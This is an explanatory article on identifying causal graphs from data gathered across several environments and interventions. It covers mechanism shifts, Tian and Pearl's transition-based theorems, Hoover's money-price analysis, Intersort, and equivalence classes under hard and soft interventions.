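# Identifying causal structure from multiple environments and distribution shifts

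## Why can data from several environments show causal direction when data from one cannot?

Causal discovery, a part of statistics and machine learning, is the attempt to work out from data which variables in a system cause which others. The data usually come from one fixed set of conditions, and they show how variables are associated but not which cause which. A controlled experiment can settle the question. When an experiment is not possible, researchers can often still observe the same system under several conditions, such as in two countries or before and after a new law, and see which features of the data change and which stay the same.

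Social scientists have long used this approach in what they call natural experiments. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, cite the well-known 1994 study by the economists Card and Krueger, which compared New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with Pennsylvania, which did not. New Jersey serves as the treatment group and Pennsylvania as the control group, although no researcher assigned them to these roles. The comparison assumes that the minimum wage affects employment in the same way in both states. Each of these conditions, together with the distribution of data it produces, is called an *environment*; other papers use domain, context, regime or setting.

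### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and the variables you can reach from it by following arrows forwards are its *descendants*. Most of the theory assumes that the graph has no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables, because adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

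The same entry uses a gas grill as its example. The height of the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), so gas level and igniter are the parents of flame. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations of this kind, one for each variable, with a noise term added to stand for every influence that the model leaves out:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

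In the standard version the noise terms Uᵢ are independent of one another. That amounts to assuming that there is no *hidden confounder*, meaning an unobserved common cause of two observed variables. Under this assumption the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Each factor describes a *mechanism*, the process that produces a variable from its parents. One can also factorise the same distribution by taking the variables in any order and conditioning each on the ones before it. But Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, note that only the causal factorisation has factors that match the equations of the model. This matters when the system changes, because a physical change alters an equation and therefore changes the matching factor.

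An intervention is a deliberate change to a variable's mechanism, and that variable is called the *intervention target*. A *hard intervention* cuts the variable off from its parents. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the gas or the igniter. Similarly, in a randomised drug trial, whether a patient takes the drug depends on a coin flip and no longer on the patient's education or health insurance. A *soft intervention* changes how a variable depends on its parents without cutting it off. An example is clogging the burner so that the flame is half as large at every gas setting. Mechanisms can also change without anyone intending it. Any change in one variable's mechanism between environments, deliberate or not, is called a *mechanism shift*.

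*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, defines *identifiable* for any causal question, whether it concerns the whole graph, a single arrow or the size of an effect. The answer is identifiable if it is the same in every model that the assumptions allow and that generates the observed distribution. If the answer differs between these models, a larger sample from the same source will not help, because they all generate the same distribution. One can then either make stronger assumptions, which allow fewer models, or bring in further distributions that a model has to reproduce.

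### What a single distribution leaves open

With two variables the difficulty is easy to see. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(x) P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y),

and the left-hand side is the causal factorisation for X → Y while the right-hand side is the one for Y → X. So whatever the joint distribution is, both graphs fit it perfectly. For categorical data Ni describes how to build the two rival models. Draw X from its own distribution, then draw an independent random number and use it to pick Y with the probabilities P(Y | X). Swapping the roles of X and Y gives a model that runs the other way and fills in the same contingency table, cell for cell. The two models still disagree about what would happen if somebody set X by hand. A hidden common cause makes a further rival. Schölkopf and colleagues use the old example of storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth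 rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and without further assumptions all three accounts can produce exactly the same distributions over the two variables.

With three or more variables, a graph can also imply that some variables are independent once others are known. The rule for reading off these independences is *d-separation* (the "d" is for "directional"). *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a UCLA blog about causality, explains it in terms of paths. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Dependence can pass along a path unless a node on the path blocks it. A *collider*, a node where two arrows on the path meet head to head, blocks the path unless one conditions on the collider or one of its descendants, that is, looks only at cases where that variable has a given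 value. Any other node blocks the path only when one conditions on it. A set of variables d-separates X from Z if conditioning on the set leaves every path between them blocked, and X and Z are then independent given the set.

The grill example makes the rule for colliders easier to understand. Suppose that whether the gas is on is unrelated to whether anyone presses the igniter. Among grills without a flame, the two are still related, because if the gas is on, nobody can have pressed the igniter.

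In the chain X → Y → Z, the only path between X and Z runs through Y, which is not a collider, so X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y. The same is true of the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z. In the collider X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y. Tests of independence can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but cannot distinguish those three from one another. More generally, Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two acyclic graphs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same adjacencies (the same pairs joined by an arrow, in either direction) and the same colliders, where a collider counts only if no arrow joins its two parents. A *Markov equivalence class* is a set of all the graphs that share these adjacencies and colliders. X →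 Y and Y → X form the smallest class with more than one member.

Graphs in the same class can imply different effects of an intervention. Ni calculates that in a linear chain X → Y → W with coefficients b and c, a unit increase in X raises W by bc. If the noise is Gaussian, the fork X ← Y → W and the reversed chain X ← Y ← W fit the same data equally well, but in both of them changing X has no effect on W. Cintron (2026) raises this problem for psychology, where researchers routinely use mediation models, in which one variable affects another through a third.

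Identifying even the equivalence class requires an assumption. If X raises Z directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through Y, X and Z are independent even though X causes Z along both paths. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that no such cancellation hides a dependence. In linear models, the parameter values that violate it exactly have measure zero, but near-cancellations cause problems in finite samples. The notebook page *Graphical Causal Models* calls unfaithfulness an "elaborate conspiracy" among the conditional distributions and adds that a change in any one of them will generally destroy it. Data from a second environment can therefore expose independences that held only because of a cancellation in the first.

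Data from a single environment can also show causal direction if we assume a suitable form for the equations. If they are linear with non-Gaussian noise, or if the noise is added to a nonlinear function of the parents, then apart from special cases only the true direction leaves noise that is independent of the cause. With unrestricted discrete mechanisms, or linear equations with Gaussian noise, one distribution identifies only the equivalence class.

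### What a second environment adds

Schölkopf and colleagues imagine two sets of weather stations, one in Austria and one in Switzerland, each recording altitude and average temperature. The countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature may be quite different. But the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics makes high places cold. If we instead factorise the joint distribution into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, both factors differ between the countries.

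For example, suppose X causes Y and both variables are either 0 or 1. Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0. X equals 1 half of the time in the first environment and 80 per cent of the time in the second, and nothing else changes.

| Quantity | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1) given X=1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(Y=1) given X=0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
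| P(Y=1) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| P(X=1) given Y=1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| P(X=1) given Y=0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The lower half of the table follows from the upper half. In the first environment, P(Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the share of Y = 1 cases with X = 1 is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. In the second, P(Y=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the share is 0.72/0.76, or 0.95.

An observer with either column alone could not tell the direction. With both columns, the graph X → Y explains the difference with one shift, in the mechanism that generates X. The graph Y → X needs two shifts, because both P(Y) and P(X | Y) have changed. This reversed graph still fits each environment perfectly, so the data don't rule it out. But it requires two supposedly separate mechanisms to have shifted together, by amounts that happen to leave P(Y | X) unchanged, and this counts against it.

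That tuning would have to be exact. Suppose X still causes Y, but we want to make Y look like the cause by moving P(Y=1) from 0.55 to 0.76 while keeping P(X | Y) fixed. Then P(X=1) has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.65, and the probability of Y = 1 has to rise from 0.9 to 0.96 when X = 1 and from 0.2 to 0.39 when X = 0. Only this combination works. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates the point with a child who puts a ball somewhere on a track and a light barrier further down that measures the ball's speed. An older child will tend to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of positions but not the relation between position and speed. Moving the light barrier changes that relation but not the distribution of positions. No comparably simple act changes the distribution of speeds while preserving the distribution of positions given speed. Someone would have to replace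 the child and move the barrier, and match the two changes to each other.

The argument assumes that mechanisms can change separately. The economist Trygve Haavelmo made an early version of this assumption, that changing one equation in a system leaves the others as they were. In 1990 Kevin Hoover, also an economist, used the resulting asymmetry to look for the direction of influence between variables such as employment and the money supply. Tian and Pearl (2001) call the assumption modularity in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, which turned the idea into theorems about whole graphs. Even when mechanisms are separate, a hidden confounder can undermine the comparison. If a common cause of X and Y changes its distribution, P(X) and P(Y | X) will usually both change, although only one thing has changed in the system.

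It also assumes that few mechanisms change at once. If P(Y | X) had changed along with P(X) in the example, each graph would have needed two shifts, and counting shifts would not have distinguished the graphs. Schölkopf and colleagues call this assumption the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, under which small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only some of the mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses it to establish direction for two variables. The hypothesis is plausible for one machine before and after a repair, but much less so for two countries. Montagna and Locatello instead allow the noise in every equation to change its distribution, but require the functions fᵢ to stay the same everywhere. Some restriction is necessary, because if every mechanism can change arbitrarily, a rival graph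 can be fitted separately to each environment, and adding environments does not help identify the causal direction.

Finally, the effects of a change must not cancel exactly. In the first environment, P(X=1) is 0.5. If the mechanism of Y changes so that the probability of Y = 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when X = 1 and rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when X = 0, the two effects offset each other and P(Y=1) stays at 0.55. On the true graph, only the mechanism of Y has changed. On the reversed graph, only P(X | Y) has changed, with the probability of X = 1 now 0.73 when Y = 1 and 0.22 when Y = 0. Each graph has one change, so counting changes can't tell them apart. Tian and Pearl exclude such cases with a condition they call influentiality, which requires that a change in a variable's mechanism alter the distribution of every one of its descendants.

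## What did Tian and Pearl show in 2001?

Tian and Pearl took from economics the idea that a change in how a system works can show the direction of causation. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to explain which relations survive such a change. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would accurately relate throttle pressure to top speed. But that relation could break down if any working part of the car changed, because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of thermodynamics and friction still hold for one part of the car when other parts change. Haavelmo called relations like these *autonomous*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. Combining several autonomous relations produces new ones that fit the same data but usually have less autonomy. He thought economists needed factual knowledge about the economy, as well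 as logic, to tell the original relations from the derived ones.

In 1953 Herbert Simon suggested that experiments, controlled or natural, could help. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, explains the suggestion with two pairs of equations. Suppose that X causes Y, with independent noise terms U and V:

X = U,  Y = θX + V

The same data also fit a pair of equations that runs the other way, with noise terms that are again uncorrelated:

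Y = U*,  X = δY + V*,  where δ = θ var(U) / (θ² var(U) + var(V))

δ depends on θ and both noise variances. A change in the variance of U, which belongs to the process that generates X, therefore changes δ but not θ. Simon's criterion also works in the other direction. If an experiment changes the distribution of X given Y but not the distribution of Y, Y must be the cause.

*The Logic of Causal Inference* (Hoover, 1990) extended this approach to nonlinear systems, and *The causal direction between money and prices* (Hoover, 1991) applied it to American data. Two variables have two marginal distributions and two conditional distributions, one for each variable given the other. A single intervention should leave exactly one of these four distributions unchanged, and which one depends on the causal direction.

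| | Stays fixed when the money process changes | Stays fixed when the price process changes |
|---|---|---|
| Money causes prices | P(prices given money) | P(money) |
| Prices cause money | P(prices) | P(money given prices) |

Hoover used the historical record to pick 1954 to mid-1966 as a quiet period without major interventions. He fitted regressions to that period, extended them back to 1950 and forward to 1985, and checked when they broke down. All the price regressions broke down around the wage and price controls of the Korean War, as expected. Over the same years, a money regression stayed almost entirely stable if it included prices but was unstable without them. This is the pattern expected if prices cause money, and Hoover concluded that money does not cause prices, contrary to the monetarist view. The evidence from after 1966 points the same way but is less clear. Hoover and Sheffrin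 later applied the method to US federal spending and taxation in *Causation, Spending, and Taxes*.

The method requires knowing which process each intervention affected, and Hoover relied on institutional history for this. Expectations are also a problem. If businesses set prices by anticipating what the central bank will do, a new monetary policy changes P(prices given money) even when money is the cause. The two mechanisms are then not separate in the way the table requires.

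### Which graphs a known shift rules out

Tian and Pearl generalised the argument to any number of variables. They assumed discrete variables, an acyclic causal graph and no hidden confounders. When the mechanism of a variable V shifts, V keeps the same parents. A hard intervention is a special case in which the new probabilities P(v | parents of V) do not depend on the parents' values.

The distributions before and after a shift form a *transition pair*, and V is the pair's *focal variable*. A *transition sequence* is a series of distributions P⁰, P¹, …, Pᵏ in which each differs from the previous one by a shift at a single focal variable. The shifts accumulate, so P² can differ from P⁰ in two mechanisms. The main theorems apply when the researcher knows every focal variable, just as Hoover knew that price controls act on prices.

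A graph is compatible with a transition pair if it can generate the earlier distribution and then, after a shift at the focal variable alone, the later one. Two graphs are indistinguishable for a given focal variable if they are compatible with the same transition pairs. Tian and Pearl proved that this happens exactly when the graphs have the same adjacencies, the same colliders and the same parents for the focal variable. A single distribution already determines the adjacencies and colliders, so the shift additionally identifies the focal variable's parents.

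The proof is short. Take two graphs, G₁ and G₂, with the same adjacencies and colliders, so that any distribution one can generate factorises along the other as well. Write A for the parents of V in G₁ and B for the parents of V in G₂, and collect the factors of all the other variables into R₁ and R₂. Then

P(v | a) R₁ = P(v | b) R₂.

Now suppose that G₁ is the true graph and the mechanism of V shifts. Only the factor for V changes, so the new joint distribution is

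P′(v | a) R₁ = P′(v | a) · [P(v | b) / P(v | a)] · R₂.

For G₂ to account for this with a shift at V alone, the new distribution must also equal P′(v | b) R₂. Equating the two expressions and cancelling R₂ gives

P′(v | a) / P(v | a) = P′(v | b) / P(v | b).

This is always true if A and B are the same set. If they differ, an arbitrary shift will not satisfy this restriction, so G₁ can generate transition pairs that G₂ cannot.

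The two-variable example from the previous section, in which X causes Y and P(X=1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8, violates the restriction under the graph Y → X. In X → Y, X has no parents, so the ratio on the left is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. In Y → X, the parent of X is Y, and the ratio on the right is 1.16 when Y = 1 and 3 when Y = 0. Anyone who knows that the shift happened at X can therefore rule out Y → X.

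Two graphs are indistinguishable from a transition sequence exactly when they share adjacencies, colliders and the parents of every focal variable, that is, every variable that has shifted. The sequence therefore determines the direction of every edge that touches a focal variable. Whether this identifies the whole graph depends on which variables shift. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply the same independences, but Y has different parents in each, so one shift at Y identifies the true graph. A shift at X identifies the true graph only if that graph is X → Y → Z, because X has the same parent, Y, in the other two. Later researchers worked out the corresponding equivalence classes for interventions on several variables at once.

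### Learning from each variable on its own

To check whether P(v | parents of V) has changed, one has to know or guess the parents of V. Tian and Pearl also worked out how much one can learn without doing so, by comparing only each variable's *marginal distribution*, which is its distribution when one ignores all the other variables. A shift at X can change only the marginals of X and its descendants. Under influentiality, which rules out exact cancellations, it changes all of them.

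After k transitions every variable has a tag of k digits, with a 1 for each transition in which its marginal changed and a 0 for each in which it did not. Variables with the same tag go into the same bucket, except that each focal variable gets a bucket to itself. Four rules then relate any two buckets, A and B:

- **R1.** If B has a 1 wherever A does, and at least one more, then nothing in A descends from anything in B. A can come before B in the causal order.
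- **R2.** If A has a 1 wherever B does, and at least one more, B can come before A.
- **R3.** If each tag has a 1 where the other has a 0, no directed path runs between the two buckets in either direction.
- **R4.** If the tags are equal and A holds a focal variable, everything in B descends from that variable.

All but R4 rest on the same reasoning. If a variable in B were an ancestor of a variable in A, any shift that changed the variable in B would also have changed the one in A. So if a transition changed B but not A, no variable in B is an ancestor of a variable in A.

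The worked example has five variables, with a shift at X followed by a shift at Y.

| Variable | Changes when X shifts | Changes when Y shifts | Tag | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | no | 10 | {X} |
| Y | no | yes | 01 | {Y} |
| Q | yes | no | 10 | {Q} |
| Z | yes | yes | 11 | {Z, W} |
| W | yes | yes | 11 | {Z, W} |

By R4, Q descends from X. By R3, no directed path joins Y to X or to Q. By R1, X, Y and Q can all come before Z and W, and because Z and W changed in both transitions, they must descend from both X and Y. None of Y, Z and W is an ancestor of Q, so X must affect Q directly, and the graph must contain X → Q. Similarly, Y must have an arrow to Z or to W, because it affects both and has no directed path to X or Q. The order of Z and W remains open, as does whether Q affects either of them.

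Some arrows cannot be detected from marginals. If X → Z → Y is in the graph, adding a direct arrow X → Y gives no variable any new descendants, so every shift changes the same marginals as before. Marginals can therefore identify at most the *transitive reduction* of the graph, the graph that remains after deleting each arrow whose start and end are also connected by a longer directed path. A sequence with a shift at every variable is enough to identify it.

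Researchers can infer less if they know that one mechanism shifted in each transition but not which one. They cannot put the focal variables in separate buckets, so the example yields only {X, Q}, {Y} and {Z, W}. They can still find the bucket that contains the focal variable, because it must come before all the other buckets that changed in that transition. For the shift at Y, this bucket is {Y}, so Y must be the focal variable. For the shift at X, it is {X, Q}, and one of these variables must cause the other, but researchers cannot tell which from the marginals. Later methods handle unknown targets by adding a variable that records the environment.

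Dropping the influentiality assumption loses more information. A changed marginal still shows that a variable descends from the focal variable, but an unchanged one leaves open whether it does. If the focal variables are also unknown, marginals give no information about the causal order.

### Adding independence tests and a Bayesian score

Conditional independence tests can reveal arrows that can't be found from the marginals alone. If X affects Y only through Z, then X and Y are independent given Z, and adding a direct arrow X → Y removes that independence. Tian and Pearl therefore combine what they learn from the marginals with the IC algorithm, which builds a graph from independence tests. The causal order limits which variables the algorithm has to condition on, and it orients edges that the tests leave undirected. If the researcher knows every focal variable and the test results are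 all correct, the output is the full class of indistinguishable graphs for the transition sequence. If some focal variables are unknown, some edges next to them may stay undirected.

The other approach is to score whole graphs. Tian and Pearl derived a formula for the joint probability of all the datasets, given a graph and the focal variables. For a variable whose mechanism never shifts, the formula pools the counts from every dataset. For a focal variable, it keeps the counts before and after the shift separate. A wrong graph tends to score badly because it leads the formula to pool data from different distributions. In the two-variable example, with X as the focal variable, the graph Y → X treats P(Y) as constant, although P(Y=1) rose from 0.55 to 0.76. The formula assumes that a mechanism's new probabilities are independent of its old ones and that no variable shifts twice. Graphs that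 are indistinguishable under the theorems receive the same score.

### How well it worked on simulated data

Tian and Pearl tested the marginal comparisons on data simulated from ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring hospital patients. To simulate a shift, they moved the probability of a variable's first state by 0.1 or 0.5 for every combination of parent values and rescaled the other states. They then used a chi-squared test to decide whether each marginal had changed. They picked the focal variables at random, counted how many of the resulting claims about pairs of variables were false, and averaged over 100 runs. The table gives the error rates with 10 focal variables and a test level of 0.01.

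| Cases per dataset | Size of shift | "Can come before" | "No directed path" | "No edge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.0081 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

With more data and larger shifts, the share of wrong claims about order fell from 13 per cent to under 1 per cent. These claims are fairly weak, though, because "X can come before Y" is also true when neither variable affects the other.

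Claims that no directed path exists were wrong at least a quarter of the time, even under the best conditions in the table, probably because effects fade along a path. False alarms occurred at about the rate set by the test level, but the test often missed real changes when the shift was small or the test level was strict. If A is a distant ancestor of B, and the test misses one change in B before a later shift affects B but not A, R3 wrongly rules out a directed path between them.

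Tian and Pearl point out that the same claims are wrong much less often if read only as saying that no arrow joins the two variables directly. Direct effects are stronger, so the test misses fewer of them. ALARM has 46 arrows among 666 pairs of variables, so guessing "no arrow" for a random pair would be wrong about 7 per cent of the time. The method's 2 per cent error rate is an improvement on guessing, but a smaller one than the figure alone suggests.

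Loosening the test level to 0.05 slightly lowered the error rate for order, from 0.13 to 0.11, with 500 cases and small shifts, but more than doubled it, from 0.0081 to 0.018, with 5,000 cases and large shifts. In both settings more pairs produced contradictory results, which the algorithm marks as unknown. Tian and Pearl name two main limits. Influentiality tends to fail in large networks, so they suggest drawing conclusions about order only for variables close to the focal one. The method also needs changes that affect one mechanism at a time.

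### A version for large sets of experiments

Biologists can now perturb genes one at a time and measure how the activity of the others changes. The data resemble many transition pairs with known focal variables, all starting from the same unperturbed distribution. In *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024) use such data to recover the causal order, again by comparing marginals.

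Their assumption, *ε-interventional faithfulness*, adds a threshold to influentiality. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between the marginal distributions of variable j with and without an intervention on variable i. The assumption is that Dᵢⱼ exceeds ε exactly when a directed path leads from i to j. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one has to move the values in one distribution to obtain the other. They show that the assumption holds with probability one, for ε = 0, in linear models with coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution, provided that the noise and the interventions can take any value. In practice ε has to be positive, because two finite samples differ slightly even when they come from the same distribution.

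Chevalley and colleagues then give each possible ordering of the d variables a score. They sum the following term over all pairs in which i received an intervention and comes before j:

(Dᵢⱼ − ε) + c·d·[1 if Dᵢⱼ > ε, otherwise 0]

Here c is a positive constant. An ordering's score rises with each detected effect that runs forwards in it and falls by ε for each forward pair with no effect. With the tags of 2001, a missed change can produce a false claim by itself, but here it is one term in a sum, so other interventions can outweigh it.

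If every variable receives an intervention and the assumption holds, the ordering with the highest score reverses no arrow of the true graph. Chevalley and colleagues note that Tian and Pearl had a similar result for this case. The new results from Chevalley and colleagues concern interventions on a random subset, where each variable is included with probability p. For an arrow i → j, intervening on i is enough to get the order right because j changes, and intervening on j is enough because i does not. Intervening on any other ancestor of j that is not an ancestor of i also works. If there are m such variables, including i and j, the chance of reversing the arrow is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Since m is at least 2, setting p = 1/2 keeps the risk for each arrow at or below 25 per cent.

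They also cover the case that caused problems in the ALARM simulations, where an intervention detectably affects only a variable's direct children. In this case, the expected number of reversed arrows in a random graph is at most d(1 − p)²/p. With 30 variables, this bound is 2.5 arrows at p = 0.75, 15 at p = 0.5 and 67.5 at p = 0.25. A sparse graph of that size would usually contain fewer than 67.5 arrows, so this simple bound is useful only when experiments cover a large share of the variables.

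Trying every ordering is impractical for more than a few variables. The Intersort algorithm first builds a graph by ranking pairs by Dᵢⱼ and adding their arrows, largest distance first. It skips any arrow that would close a cycle and stops when the distances fall below ε. It then takes an ordering from this graph and improves the score by moving one variable at a time. On five-variable graphs, where an exact search is feasible, its error was close to that of the best-scoring ordering.

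Chevalley and colleagues compared Intersort with four existing methods on linear data, two kinds of nonlinear data and simulated gene expression. Each dataset had 5,000 observational samples and 100 per intervention. With 30 variables, Intersort reversed fewer arrows than the others in almost every setting, and its error fell as interventions covered more variables. When interventions covered a quarter or half of the variables, however, GIES, which assumes linear relations, did better on linear data, and DCDI, which fits neural networks, did better on data generated by neural networks.

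These results are encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favoured Intersort. PC and EASE were designed for observational data only, and PC and GIES produce graphs, which the researchers had to convert into orderings. All the data were simulated, and in the linear data and one of the two nonlinear types, the interventions set variables to constants between 1 and 5 in absolute value. With weaker interventions, more effects would fall below ε.

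Scale was also a problem. For larger systems, Chevalley and colleagues reported results only for the initial ranking step. Its errors often exceeded the theoretical bounds, which apply only to the best-scoring ordering. *Efficient Differentiable Discovery of Causal Order* (2024) replaces the search with a differentiable version of the score, so standard gradient-based optimisation can handle more variables. An ordering still does not determine which arrows exist. To find them, researchers can regress each variable on those before it and keep the ones that help predict it.

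## How much of the graph do interventions with known targets reveal?

Tian and Pearl's theorem covers shifts that affect one known variable at a time. Many experiments affect several at once, as when a chemical added to a cell alters the activity of multiple proteins. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) extended the theory to such experiments. For a given list of intervention targets, two graphs belong to the same *interventional equivalence class* if both can generate the same collections of distributions, with one distribution for each environment. Even unlimited data from those environments cannot distinguish between graphs in the same class.

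### Hard interventions

A hard intervention has the same effect as deleting every arrow that points into its targets. Hauser and Bühlmann proved that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same adjacencies and colliders, and their adjacencies still match after the deletions for each intervention on the list.

The intervention removes an arrow between a target and a non-target if the arrow points into the target, and keeps it if the arrow points away. Two graphs that differ in the arrow's direction therefore have different adjacencies after the intervention, which identifies the direction. The intervention removes an arrow between two targets whichever way it points, so it gives no direct information about that arrow. Once some directions are known, others may follow, because the opposite direction would create a cycle or a collider that the independence tests have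 already excluded.

Suppose nine variables form a line, X₁ to X₉, with no colliders. Nine graphs fit the data collected without intervention, one for each choice of starting variable, with all arrows pointing away from it. Intervening on X₅ identifies the direction of both its edges. If X₅ is the start, this determines the whole graph. Otherwise, it shows which side the start is on and leaves four possible graphs. Intervening on X₁ instead would leave eight, unless X₁ is the start.

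The theorem requires that, for every variable, at least one environment does not intervene on that variable. Observational data always meet this condition. If the condition fails, even adjacencies may be impossible to recover. For example, if the only data come from an experiment that randomises X₁, then X₁ and X₂ are independent both when X₂ causes X₁ and when neither causes the other.

### Soft interventions

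Biologists often cannot carry out a hard intervention. Techniques that suppress or activate a gene may have only a modest effect, and even an attempt to delete a gene may fail in some cells. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) therefore covers soft as well as hard interventions on directed acyclic graphs (DAGs).

Interventions can be represented by adding a node to the graph for each one, with an arrow to each of its targets. We can then use d-separation to find which conditional distributions stay the same. If a set of variables C, together with the nodes for the other interventions, d-separates A from an intervention's node, then P(A | C) is the same under that intervention as in the observational data. When observational data are available, two graphs belong to the same equivalence class exactly when their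 enlarged graphs have the same adjacencies and unshielded colliders. This is Verma and Pearl's criterion for a single distribution, applied to the enlarged graphs.

Take the chain 1 → 2 → 3, with observational data, an intervention on 2 and a separate intervention on 3. Call the added nodes I₂ and I₃. The enlarged graph implies three invariances:

- P(x₁) is the same in all three environments.
- P(x₃ | x₂) is the same in the observational data and under the intervention on 2.
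- P(x₂ | x₁) is the same in the observational data and under the intervention on 3.

The observational data alone cannot rule out two alternative graphs, the fork 1 ← 2 → 3 and the reversed chain 1 ← 2 ← 3. The table shows which invariances each graph implies and which colliders the added nodes create.

| Graph | P(x₁) invariant | P(x₃) given x₂ invariant | P(x₂) given x₁ invariant | New colliders |
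|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | yes | yes | yes | I₂ → 2 ← 1 and I₃ → 3 ← 2 |
| 1 ← 2 → 3 | no | yes | yes | I₃ → 3 ← 2 |
| 1 ← 2 ← 3 | no | no | no | I₂ → 2 ← 3 |

In both rival graphs, variable 1 descends from 2, so an intervention on 2 should change P(x₁). If P(x₁) stays the same, either rival could be correct only if effects cancelled exactly. The reversed chain also conflicts with the other two invariances. In that graph, 2 is a collider between I₂ and 3, so the distribution of 3 given 2 depends on I₂. Because 3 causes 2 directly, an intervention on 3 also changes the distribution of 2 given 1.

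The new colliders also explain why soft interventions identify as much as hard ones when observational data are available. All the enlarged graphs have the same added nodes and arrows, so they can differ only in whether a target has a parent that is not itself a target. That depends on the direction of the edges between targets and non-targets, which a hard intervention also reveals. Tian and Pearl's theorem already implied this result for interventions on one variable at a time. Hauser and Bühlmann conjectured it for several targets, and Yang and colleagues proved it.

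The equivalence assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, the strength of an intervention matters. Hauser and Bühlmann (2015) illustrate this in *Jointly interventional and observational data* with a linear model in which X₁ causes X₂ with coefficient β and both have mean zero. Setting X₁ to a value u moves the mean of X₂ to βu. If u is extreme enough, a single measurement can reveal the effect. If u is zero, only the variance of X₂ changes, and detecting that takes many measurements.

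### Soft interventions without observational data

Suppose that 1 causes 2, and that the only data come from a soft intervention on 1 (environment A) and a soft intervention on 2 (environment B). Write P without a superscript for the mechanisms before any intervention. On the true graph, 1 → 2, the two distributions factorise as

Pᴬ(x₁, x₂) = Pᴬ(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁)

Pᴮ(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) Pᴮ(x₂ | x₁)

The reversed graph, 1 ← 2, fits equally well with its own original mechanisms, Q:

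Pᴬ(x₁, x₂) = Q(x₂) Pᴬ(x₁ | x₂)

Pᴮ(x₁, x₂) = Pᴮ(x₂) Q(x₁ | x₂)

The second pair works if Q(x₂) is the distribution of x₂ in environment A and Q(x₁ | x₂) is the conditional distribution in environment B. This is possible for any two joint distributions. Each original mechanism operates in only one environment, so we can't check whether it stays the same in another, and the direction remains undetermined.

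With hard interventions on 1 and on 2, observational data would be unnecessary, because the variables would still be dependent in the environment that sets the cause and independent in the one that sets the effect.

For larger graphs, Yang and colleagues treat one of the interventional datasets as if it were observational. Any other dataset then differs from it at the targets of both interventions. In the two-variable case, this amounts to a single intervention on 1 and 2 together, which leaves no non-target to compare with. With three variables and soft interventions on 2 and on 3, it amounts to an intervention on 2 and 3 together. That intervention still identifies the true graph if it is 1 → 2 → 3, because 2 has a parent outside the target set, but it can't distinguish the fork from the reversed chain.

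### How many experiments identify the whole graph?

One way to find the causal graph is to take each pair of variables, randomise one of them, and hold all the variables outside the pair fixed, repeating this for every combination of their values. For ten genes, each with three activity levels, this would take at least 295,245 experiments in the worst case. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) showed in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that nine are enough if researchers also use conditional independence tests.

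Their result applies to systems of more than two variables in which each experiment randomises at most one variable. Randomising a variable shows the direction of every edge that touches it, because a neighbour is an effect if it varies with the randomised variable and a cause if it does not. Independence tests in the same experiment show which of the remaining variables are adjacent. After N − 1 experiments, only one variable has not been randomised, and the experiments on its neighbours have oriented all its edges.

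In the worst case, every strategy needs at least N − 1 experiments for N variables, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. The worst case occurs when there is an arrow between every pair of variables and the researchers happen to randomise effects before their causes. Suppose Z causes Y and both cause X. Randomising X shows only that X causes neither of the others and that Y and Z are adjacent. Randomising Y then settles the rest. Passive observation counts as an experiment here, and for some graphs a plan that includes it needs more than N − 1 experiments. N − 1 is also not always enough when there are only two variables, because identifying the graph can take two experiments.

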